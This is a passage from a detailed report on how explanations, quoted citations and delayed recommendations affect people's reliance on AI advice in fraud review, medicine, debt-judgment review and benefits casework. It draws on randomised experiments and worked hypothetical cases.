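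Jesus and colleagues (2021) had found in favour of explanations in the earlier experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several of its features at once, including the share of fraudulent cases. They also used a new measure that weighted errors by their cost, but this can't fully explain the reversal, because ordinary accuracy showed no significant gain either.

The share of fraudulent cases alone can determine whether explanations raise or lower accuracy. In a hypothetical example, not drawn from either experiment, explanations make analysts more suspicious, so they catch 10 more of every 100 frauds but block 5 more of every 100 honest purchases. If half of 2,000 transactions are fraudulent, the analysts make 100 more right decisions and 50 more wrong ones, and accuracy rises. If 15% are fraudulent, they make 30 more right decisions and 85 more wrong ones, and accuracy falls. An agency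 whose vendor tested on a half-fraudulent sample should therefore ask for a new test.

Another possible reason is that the analysts had learned to ignore the explanations after seeing all three kinds in the first experiment.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect experts from a bad model. Their randomised experiment, published in 2023, included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It ran in 13 US states from April 2022 to January 2023, according to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine. The researchers assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

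Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two came without AI advice. For some of the others, the advice came from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased. One version rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap marking the areas of the patient's chest X-ray that the model had relied on.

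The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were about 73% accurate without advice. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, also reports the result for the biased model with explanations.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
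| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some heatmaps clearly marked irrelevant areas, such as regions of low bone density in older patients. Jabbour suggests the explanations helped little because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

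Heatmaps are especially hard to interpret because they show which parts of an image the model used, but not what information it took from them. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a rib has to work out that the model is using bone density as a substitute for age. A line reading "patient is over 80: +30" would have made the bias much easier to notice. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on heatmaps, but weaker evidence against listing factors in plain words.

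In Allegheny County, by contrast, call workers who could open the original records often resisted faulty scores that came with no explanation at all.

Later work has mostly found the same lack of benefit. In an experiment described in the medical-imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. After they also saw the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, although they had become more confident.

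Language models can now write fluent explanations of a prediction, which may make the problem worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that these explanations led people to follow predictions more often. Much of the increase was in following wrong predictions, and overall accuracy barely changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations had a similar effect on how often people followed advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

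### Counsellors who contest a fraud flag

Most of these experiments show the explanation to the person who makes the decision. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, instead designed an explanation for social counsellors, who help clients understand and challenge the decisions of a welfare-fraud detection system. They identified what information counsellors needed, then built and evaluated rough sketches and a more finished interface.

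The counsellors prioritized information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations that were short, easy to understand and sensitive to how clients might feel. The list of factors gives Ruth a reason to object, but a counsellor helping her would also need to know who supplied the $3,200 figure, how to get it corrected and how long she has to object.

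The counsellors were interested in exploring predictions while the Larimer screeners were indifferent to the sandbox, probably because their roles differ. A screener has minutes to make her own decision, whereas a counsellor already doubts the decision and is looking for the fact that would overturn it. An agency might therefore buy a what-if tool for appeals and leave it out of the screen that caseworkers use every day.

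Clients would struggle to use counterfactuals to contest a decision without help. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals alone are unlikely to be enough for this, and warns against treating them as an easy solution. An answer like "send the May pay slip" helps someone who thinks the decision is right and wants to know what to change. But a client who thinks it is wrong needs evidence of the mistake, and has to know which changes to ask about. The paper proposes letting people request several explanations, with help from caseworkers who understand the program, the law and the statistics.

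Buszydlik and colleagues make a related point about a fraud model that a major Dutch city once used in its welfare system: explanation methods describe the model but rarely take account of the institution around it. Schmude and colleagues also found that a human has to remain involved when people contest decisions. Their findings are qualitative, so they show what counsellors want from an interface but not how many false accusations it would help overturn.

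### What the pooled experiments show

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result in standard deviations to compare tasks scored on different scales. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

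Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into these features and study how to divide work between people and AI. This goes somewhat further than the evidence supports, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks and participants. The analysis also groups heatmaps with lists of factors, so the average could hide the benefit of one kind of explanation. The researchers suspect that the effect of explanations depends on features such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

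A newer synthesis by the same researchers is more favourable. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Their 26 October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and the improvement was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

The new analysis doesn't overturn the earlier finding for a score like Ruth's, because it excludes experiments with simple predictive models, the usual source of risk scores. It links explanations to a larger gain over people working alone, but explanations can produce that gain by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are. The paper reports no link between explanations and outperforming whichever is better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers call this part of the analysis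 exploratory and say it doesn't establish causes. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and did only small checks of their own on the AI agents' work.

### Whether researchers tested the wrong explanations

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested general-purpose methods. TreeSHAP and LIME produce the same kind of list of factors for a fraudulent purchase, a sick patient or an application for food aid. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this argument about their own negative result and call for methods designed for particular uses.

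Their analysts wanted two things that the list of six coloured factors did not provide. They wanted to see how the highlighted factors had related to past decisions, so that they could learn when to trust them. They also wanted the software to save them time by using the explanation to rearrange the screen and bring the relevant information forward.

For Ruth's caseworker, a display designed for the task might leave out the points and show the $3,200 from the wage database beside the $2,200 on the April pay slip, with the date and source of each. The caseworker could see at once that one of the figures must be wrong, without needing to know what a Shapley value is. If explanations help mainly by making an answer easy to check, as Fok and Weld argue, this design should do better than a list of contributions.

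The reply is reasonable, but it is still a hypothesis, since Amarasinghe and colleagues did not build and test a task-specific explanation. Anyone can answer a failed experiment by saying a better design would have worked, so a vendor who makes this argument should name the errors its display is supposed to expose. The agency can then put those errors into closed cases and count how many its caseworkers find with the display and how many they find with the score alone.

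## Showing the passage or rule behind the advice

Nobody can check a fraud score of 81 by hand, but Ruth's caseworker can compare two wage figures in a few seconds. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow this kind of check. An explanation is worth showing if it lets a caseworker verify the AI's answer with less effort than working it out herself.

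Their main example is a maze. Finding a way through a large maze can take minutes, while following a line that someone else has drawn takes seconds. If the line crosses a wall, the route is wrong. It doesn't matter whether the line shows how the AI really found the exit, so an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model.

Highlighting a passage can work for one question and fail for another. If the software highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace, the reader knows where he was born. But if it highlights the praise in a film review, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer liked the film, because the rest of the review may be negative.

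The theory fits the 29 earlier tests that Fok and Weld list, but they already knew the results when they decided which explanations let people check the AI's answer. A stronger test would vary how much effort checking takes and measure the effect on over-reliance.

### Experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people recruited online had to find the correct exit from mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

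People who saw the line followed wrong advice less often on the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but the line made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right") removed the benefit, presumably because following the words through a maze takes almost as much work as solving it.

The researchers also tried making the error more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never followed wrong advice, but the test was small and exploratory. In another experiment, people followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

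These results support the view that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. But the mazes were easier to check than most eligibility decisions, since everyone knows what a wall is and the line always showed the error.

### How quick a check has to be

Let s be the time a caseworker needs to work out an answer herself and c the time she needs to check the tool's answer. Let q be the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, and L the time she would be willing to spend to avoid one wrong answer. Following the tool without checking has an expected cost of qL. Checking costs c + qs, because she has to work out the answer herself whenever the check exposes a mistake. Checking is the cheapest option when

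**c < (1 − q)s and c < q(L − s)**

Suppose looking up a rule takes 10 minutes and the caseworker would spend two hours to avoid a wrong answer. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, checking its answer is worthwhile as long as it takes less than nine minutes. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, checking has to take less than 2.2 minutes. The more accurate the tool is, the quicker the check must be to be worth a busy caseworker's time.

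The value of L also depends on who sets it. If the caseworker has a full queue and would spend only 30 minutes to avoid a mistake, the limit for the less accurate tool falls from nine minutes to two. Ruth would probably want her to spend longer. The calculation also assumes that a check always exposes a wrong answer, but checking a quotation often doesn't.

### An assistant for debt judgments in Los Angeles

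The most developed example of cited advice comes from a court. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person never responds, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the company made without hearing the other side. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so usually only the court checks the company's papers for mistakes.

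The court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to staff for review. A file averages about 55 pages, and staff attorneys spend about four minutes checking it against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to firms that buy unpaid debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the firm should have corrected before judgment.

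The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool called the Default Assistant. It works in six steps:

1. Legal experts divide the law into seven requirements, and each requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment.
2. The software converts the court filings, some of which are scanned images, into text and stores each page separately.
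3. For each question, it retrieves the four or ten pages that best match a prepared search.
4. A language model picks out the sentences and tables needed to answer the question.
5. The software looks for each of these extracts in the original file, replaces it with an exact copy, and discards any it can't find.
6. The model uses the remaining extracts to write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and a short explanation with citations.

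The reviewer sees the quotations under the recommendation and can open the original page with the passage highlighted. A case that fails any of the smaller questions fails the whole requirement.

Searching the original file for each extract protects against invented quotations, but it does not test whether a quotation answers the question or whether the software retrieved the right pages.

### Results of the trial

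Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. Everyone had 80 minutes of training, the same checklist, the same files and up to 10 minutes per case. The researchers collected 204 case reviews from each group.

The assistant raised average accuracy on a requirement by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. The 6.0% in the paper's abstract is the same gain as a relative increase. Average time per requirement fell by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37.

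In the table below, a defect is a requirement that the case does not meet. Precision is the share of the reviewers' rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of defects they caught. Each cell shows the result without the assistant, then with it.

| Requirement | Defects | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 32 | 78% → 88% | 41% → 57% | 91% → 97% | 34% |
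| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% → 95% | 30% → 57% | 79% → 86% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% → 92% | 34% → 57% | 68% → 63% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 6 | 88% → 93% | 12% → 21% | 50% → 50% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% → 98% | – | – | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% → 99% | – | – | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% → 91% | 46% → 49% | 61% → 94% | 24% |

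The accuracy gains were statistically significant for the first three requirements. The time savings were significant for all except the chain of owners and the proof of agreement.

Each group made 1,428 decisions about individual requirements. Based on the published rates, reviewers without the assistant missed about 22 defects and flagged about 145 that weren't there, while reviewers with it missed about 14 and wrongly flagged about 77. Nearly 90% of the reduction in errors therefore came from fewer false objections, which mainly helps the companies asking for judgment.

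Missed defects are the mistakes that hurt debtors, and six of the eight extra defects that reviewers caught with the assistant were amounts requested that didn't match the complaint. Among the 11 cases with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, reviewers rejected eight without the assistant and nine with it. Both kinds of mistake became less common overall, so the assistant improved the reviews however a court weights them, but the evidence that it protects debtors is weak.

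The real court may make a different mix of mistakes from the students in the trial. It had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The students were much more inclined to object. An assistant might therefore catch more missed defects in court than it did in the trial, or attorneys with four minutes per case might just accept what it recommends.

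Reviewers can also score well on single requirements and still make mistakes in many cases. If mistakes on the seven requirements were independent, reviewers would get all seven right in about 42% of cases without the assistant and 63% with it. An agency that tests a rule-by-rule tool should measure accuracy on whole decisions as well as on single rules.

### Over-reliance and the missing comparison

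Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although the differences were not shown to be statistically significant. They still relied on it too much at times. Across the requirements, they tended to accept a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

The trial can't show how much the citations helped, because no group saw recommendations without them. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so a bare "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" could have raised their accuracy too. It could also have saved time, as a bare fraud score did for the analysts at the online retailer.

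Two results fit the theory that citations make checking easier. Time savings were largest on requirements that involve searching several pages for a particular fact, but this is weak evidence, because students who trusted the assistant without reading its citations would also save the most time on long searches. Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting relevant text cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

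The students were new to this work. Months of daily use might make people more careless, or more alert to the assistant's weak points. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which could show how attorneys use the assistant under normal time pressure.

### Screening patients for clinical trials

Hospitals face a similar task when they decide whether a patient can join a clinical trial. Staff compare long medical records with a list of criteria, and one unmet criterion can exclude the patient. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues of cancer patients' records. In that study, people working with AI matched the accuracy of manual review and took substantially less time.

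*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that screening time fell by 42.6% in a user study of another system, TrialGPT. TrialGPT judged 87.3% of individual criteria correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge every criterion correctly for about a quarter of patients in a trial with ten criteria. According to the review, nobody has yet shown whether the time savings carry over to routine work.

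Some tools working alone do better than staff. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that the RECTIFIER system was 97.9% to 100% accurate across 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained study staff. That result measures the accuracy of the advice, but doesn't show whether staff who read it would notice the remaining errors. Like the court trial, these results don't separate the effect of showing the evidence from the effect of giving an answer.

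### Physicians and supporting citations

A citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the skin-disease experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the model's answers came with passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. The physicians had to rate whether each passage contained enough information to support the model's answer before they could change their own answers.

The researchers then compared RAIR and RSR according to these ratings.

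| | No passage judged supportive | At least one passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (corrections accepted) | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| RSR (right answers kept) | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

When the model was wrong but a physician thought a passage supported its answer, the physician gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no passage seemed to support the wrong answer, this happened in two of 25 cases.

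The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The physicians judged the passages themselves after seeing the model's answer, and no group saw answers without citations. A physician who already found a wrong answer persuasive may, for that reason, have both read the passage generously and changed her mind. Questions with misleading passages may also have been harder. The 57-point gap therefore does not measure how much harm a citation does, and its size is uncertain because it rests on only 48 decisions.

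Supportive passages were still a useful sign that an answer was right. For 192 questions, three physicians rated the passages, and the researchers used the majority view. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions with at least one supportive passage and 65.8% of the rest. These figures imply 24 wrong answers, 11 of which came with a supportive passage. Someone who trusted every answer with a supportive passage would therefore have missed nearly half of the model's mistakes.

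Chanda and colleagues suggest that the physicians didn't reliably distinguish passages that prove an answer from passages that only discuss the same subject. A passage may discuss the right disease and drug but leave out the fact that makes the answer correct. The physicians were also asked not to consult other sources, so they couldn't look for evidence against the model's answer.

### When a real quotation supports a wrong answer

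The same thing could easily happen to Ruth. Gosciak and colleagues describe a test question about a client who receives a cash gift from a family member, which counts as income. Suppose a chatbot quotes that rule when the caseworker asks about the $250 from Ruth's brother. The quotation is real, current and about money from relatives. But the brother pays the bank directly, so a different rule applies and the $250 is not income.

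To catch this mistake, the caseworker has to notice that the quoted rule covers money paid to the household and check that condition against the bank statement. Confirming that the quotation appears in the manual would not reveal the mistake. A designer could make the comparison easier by showing the two side by side, for example "The rule applies to cash the household receives" and "The file shows payments to the bank".

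Legal research tools can cite real provisions that don't support their answers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* includes a question about whether states may deduct SNAP overpayments from a person's unemployment benefits. One system cited real provisions on recovering SNAP debts and on child support, but they did not give states that power. The answer would look well sourced to anyone who checked only that the provisions existed.

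Quoting the source makes some mismatches easier to spot. Nava PBC's *Refining an AI chatbot that cites its sources* gives the example of a chatbot answering a question about the Earned Income Tax Credit with a quotation about the Child Tax Credit. The user could see the wrong program's name in the quotation. If the chatbot had only linked to a long document, anyone who didn't open it would have missed the mistake.

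### Evidence that never reaches the screen

A quotation can prove that a file contains something, but not that something is missing from it. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where a line that crosses a wall shows that one route is wrong but not that there is no way out.

Suppose a tool recommends counting the $250 as income because it found "no evidence that a relative makes the payments". The bank's letter says the brother makes them, but the letter is on a page the tool didn't retrieve. The caseworker can check every quotation on the screen and find nothing wrong. She has to search the file herself to find the letter, though the tool was supposed to save her that work.

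The problem matters most for wrongful denials, because a refusal may rest on the claim that a document is missing, which the tool can't prove by quoting a passage. A caseworker can quickly confirm that a pay slip shows $2,200, but has to look through the whole file to confirm that it contains no pharmacy receipts. Quotations may therefore make refusals much harder to check than awards, which usually rest on documents the tool can quote.

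Even a recommendation supported by a good quotation can be wrong if another document contradicts the quotation. In a debt case, the complaint might give one date for the last payment and an account statement another. If the assistant quotes only the complaint, the reviewer has no reason to suspect a conflict. Worledge and colleagues report that their software rarely failed to retrieve relevant pages in the 20 cases they used to develop it, but reviewers will stop looking for a failure they rarely see.

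As with a risk score, the tool can at least list what it didn't read, along with the search terms it used for anything it reports missing. It can also withhold a recommendation. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a system for cancer trials that classifies patients as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. When information is missing or unclear, the system emails the investigator and uses the reply to reclassify the patient. The researchers tested it on synthetic cases, so its value with real records is unknown.

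Before recommending a refusal, a benefits tool that worked this way would ask Ruth's caseworker who pays the $250. This would help only when the tool detected that information was missing. If it had found the rule on cash gifts and treated the question as settled, nothing would prompt it to ask.

### Policy chatbots that quote the manual

The Default Assistant quotes facts from a case file. The chatbots that organisations are building for SNAP staff mostly quote policy, and the caseworker supplies the facts in her question. If she misdescribes a payment by typing "my client's brother gives her $250 a month", even a correct answer to her question, with an accurate quotation, will be about the wrong kind of payment.

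Nava PBC's chatbot gives a short answer in plain language, followed by a quotation from its source. Staff who help people apply for benefits had told the company that they would trust the tool more if they could see the exact text. Nava restricts the chatbot to official documents that caseworkers already train on, such as Maryland's SNAP handbook, and instructs it to tell users when those documents don't contain an answer.

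The length of the quotation mattered because users were often on the phone with a client, and one said they could put people on hold for only two minutes at a time. Policy manuals can run to more than 1,000 pages, so the software divides them into pieces and searches for the ones closest to the question. Nava PBC tried three ways of doing this.

| Text the model received | Quotation the user saw | Result |
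|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocks of about 500 words | The same blocks | Better answers, but quotations that were hard to read |
| Single paragraphs or lists | The same paragraphs or lists | Readable quotations, but worse answers |
| Whole sections, divided into paragraphs | Only the most relevant paragraphs | Good answers and readable quotations |

The fixed blocks often began in the middle of one topic and ended in the middle of another. Single paragraphs were easier to read but gave the model too little context. The third design gave the model more text than the user had to read. The company made these observations while developing the tool, not in a controlled test.

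Short quotations make advice easier to check, but they can leave out an exception. If the paragraph on cash gifts appears without the next one, on payments to creditors, the caseworker doesn't see the text that would have revealed the mistake about Ruth. An interface could show the relevant paragraph first and let the caseworker open the full section, with its heading and neighbouring rules, in one click.

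Another problem is that the quoted passage can be harder to read than the answer it supports. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report that the chatbot's answers averaged a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, while the source manuals require college-level reading. This difference gives caseworkers a reason to skip the passage they need to check the answer.

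Chen and colleagues also ran a 14-week pilot of the chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used it, submitting an average of 14 questions each, and use declined over time. The evaluation estimates that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, but its evidence on accuracy comes from the SNAP experiment, in which the suggestions didn't quote policy. The pilot compared caseworkers with and without the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the quotations themselves helped caseworkers catch errors.

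Other organisations are adopting the same approach. In May, Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on government technology, announced a SNAP Policy Navigator with the AI company Anthropic. The tool answers questions using federal regulations and state manuals, cites its sources and suggests next steps, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026). It explains policy but leaves the eligibility decision to the caseworker.

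Code for America says verified policy will be behind every response. That should reduce invented rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the tool has chosen the right rule or applied it correctly. A buyer should ask how often the cited passage exists and how often it proves the answer.

Chanda and colleagues recommend a design for future research that would show whether quoting policy helps caseworkers catch errors. It presents right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that only shares its subject, one that contradicts it, or no passage. An agency could run a smaller version with closed cases, assigning the passages at random. If caseworkers accepted more wrong answers with a passage that only shared the subject than with no passage, the citations would be causing some of the errors they were meant to prevent.

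## Withholding or delaying the tool's recommendation

When a chatbot quotes a rule below its answer, the caseworker has usually read the answer first, so she checks the chatbot's conclusion instead of forming her own. An interface can also withhold the recommendation until she has thought about the case, or never show it.

Suppose Marcus Hale, a 52-year-old warehouse worker, claims a disability benefit for people whose health will keep them from any full-time job for at least a year. In March, a doctor examined his back for the agency and reported that he could work sitting down. An operation in June failed, and in September his surgeon wrote that he can't sit for more than 20 minutes. Marcus qualifies, but the tool gives too much weight to the March report and recommends refusing his claim.

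### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. A caseworker who opened Marcus's file without a recommendation would probably notice that the surgeon's letter is newer than the agency's March report. If "Refuse: can do seated work" is at the top of her screen, she is more likely to read the file for reasons to agree. She then sees the March report as the main evidence and the letter as a favour from the surgeon to his patient.

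When people give their answers as numbers, researchers can measure how far advice moves them:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, the average weight given to the AI's advice was 0.51, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. On average, the experts moved about halfway to the AI's estimate. The estimate had more influence when they were short of time.

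Moving halfway towards the tool's estimate can be sensible, since the average of two equally good estimates is often better than either. It does harm when people move as far towards bad advice as towards good. A caseworker also has to turn her estimate into a yes or a no. If she puts the chance that Marcus is ineligible at 40% and the tool puts it at 90%, halfway is 65%. If she refuses claims when that chance is above 50%, she would switch from awarding to refusing. If she treats a wrongful denial as five times as bad as a wrongful award, the threshold is 83% and she would still award.

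Even a small mark on the screen can anchor an expert's judgment. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists examined dog X-rays with help from an AI that gave its confidence in each possible finding. A red triangle appeared when the confidence reached 60%. The researchers estimated that reaching this threshold made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding if they saw the AI's output from the start, and 11 points more likely if they had to answer before seeing it.

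### Four designs for one claim

| Design | What the caseworker sees in Marcus's case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | The file. She records "award" or "refuse", then sees the recommendation and can change her answer | She clicks anything to reach the recommendation, or clings to a wrong first answer |
| On request or after a delay | The file, with the recommendation behind a button or a 30-second wait | She presses the button at once, or reads her email while she waits |
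| For and against | Reasons to award and reasons to refuse, with no recommendation | The tool makes the wrong side look stronger |
| Evidence alone | The March report and the September letter, with no argument or recommendation | The tool leaves out the letter |

A caseworker who has to judge the case first, or wait for the tool's recommendation, still sees it eventually and can use it to correct her own mistakes. If the tool gives her only arguments or evidence, she has to reach the conclusion herself.

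### The 2021 experiment on forced deliberation

Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They recruited 199 people online, showed them photographs of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

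Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. To see them, others first had to give their own answer, press a button or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Answer first, button or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

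The three forced designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. When the suggestion was wrong, participants using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI. The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also used good advice less. Judging from the published averages, when the advice was correct, participants were right about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with the designs that forced deliberation. Vasconcelos and colleagues make the same criticism of forced deliberation.

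Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The more someone liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. On average, though, the dislike was mild. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants rated the forced designs 3.62 out of 5 and the immediate ones 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forced deliberation helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't when the task was to find the best replacement ingredient. But when the AI was wrong, both groups became much better at spotting which ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 points, so the design may also work with staff who don't enjoy hard thinking.

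### Tests with professionals

In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 radiologists did a task from their own job, looking for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight recorded their answers before they saw it.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed it less, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to agree most, they were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the recommendation immediately. When the AI was right, they were 94% accurate, compared with 96% for the other group. Overall, those who answered first were 90% accurate and the other group 91%, while the AI alone scored 94%. The study was too small to establish differences of this size.

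The radiologists almost never changed an answer once they had given it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the number of times they disagreed with the AI. Answering first kept them from anchoring on the AI's answers, but they anchored on their own instead. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be a caseworker who commits to "refuse" and then doesn't phone Marcus's surgeon.

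Physicians changed their answers more readily in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). The 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing its advice and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the advice.

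The results may have differed because the chatbot compared its opinion with the physician's and commented on each disagreement, while the radiologists saw only flags and percentages. The chatbot trial doesn't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the chatbot alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. Physicians who saw the chatbot's advice first did 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps, as one would expect when the advice is good.

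The chatbot also anchored on the physicians' answers, which it received with each case, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers. A benefits tool should therefore store its recommendation before it receives the caseworker's first judgement, or it may repeat her mistake as if it were a second opinion.

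Experts who answer before seeing the tool's recommendation can still defer to it. Physicians in the skin-disease experiment by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, but they often abandoned correct answers when the model was wrong. None of these experiments with professionals tested a button for requesting the recommendation or a forced wait before it appears.

### Reasons for and against each outcome

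Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a for-and-against display on a legal task. They recruited 450 members of the public in Germany through an online panel. Each person read a simulated social media feed of 12 posts, reported the two that were illegal and chose which provision of German criminal law each one broke.

A third of the participants had no AI, a third saw one recommended provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers gave both AI groups correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. The wrong advice pointed to a provision that was similar to the correct one (such as incitement instead of hate speech), too broad, or irrelevant. The recommendation display highlighted the wrong provision, while the for-and-against display gave it stronger arguments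 than the other provisions.

| | One recommendation with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gain when the AI was wrong is large. The 4.7-point loss when it was right may be due to chance, but the researchers could not rule out a real loss. If both figures are accurate, showing arguments for and against leads to more right answers overall than showing a recommendation only when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time (28 ÷ 32.7). With a tool that is 95% accurate, people would choose the right provision 81.6% of the time with arguments for and against and 84.7% of the time with a recommendation.

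The gain was largest for the similar provisions, the most misleading kind of error, and smallest for the irrelevant ones, which people often rejected anyway. The mistake in Marcus's case is also plausible, since the March report does describe him as able to work.

Although the design improved participants' choices, two independent raters found no reliable difference between the groups in the quality of the reasons participants had to write for each report. An agency that adopts this design has little reason to expect it to improve the reasons in its refusal letters.

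### Evidence without an answer

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by the Gemini chatbot were accurate. They compared nine displays, each showing different parts of an AI fact-checker's work, with giving people no help. The fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict. About 72 people used each display. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, of which it judged 60.5% correctly.

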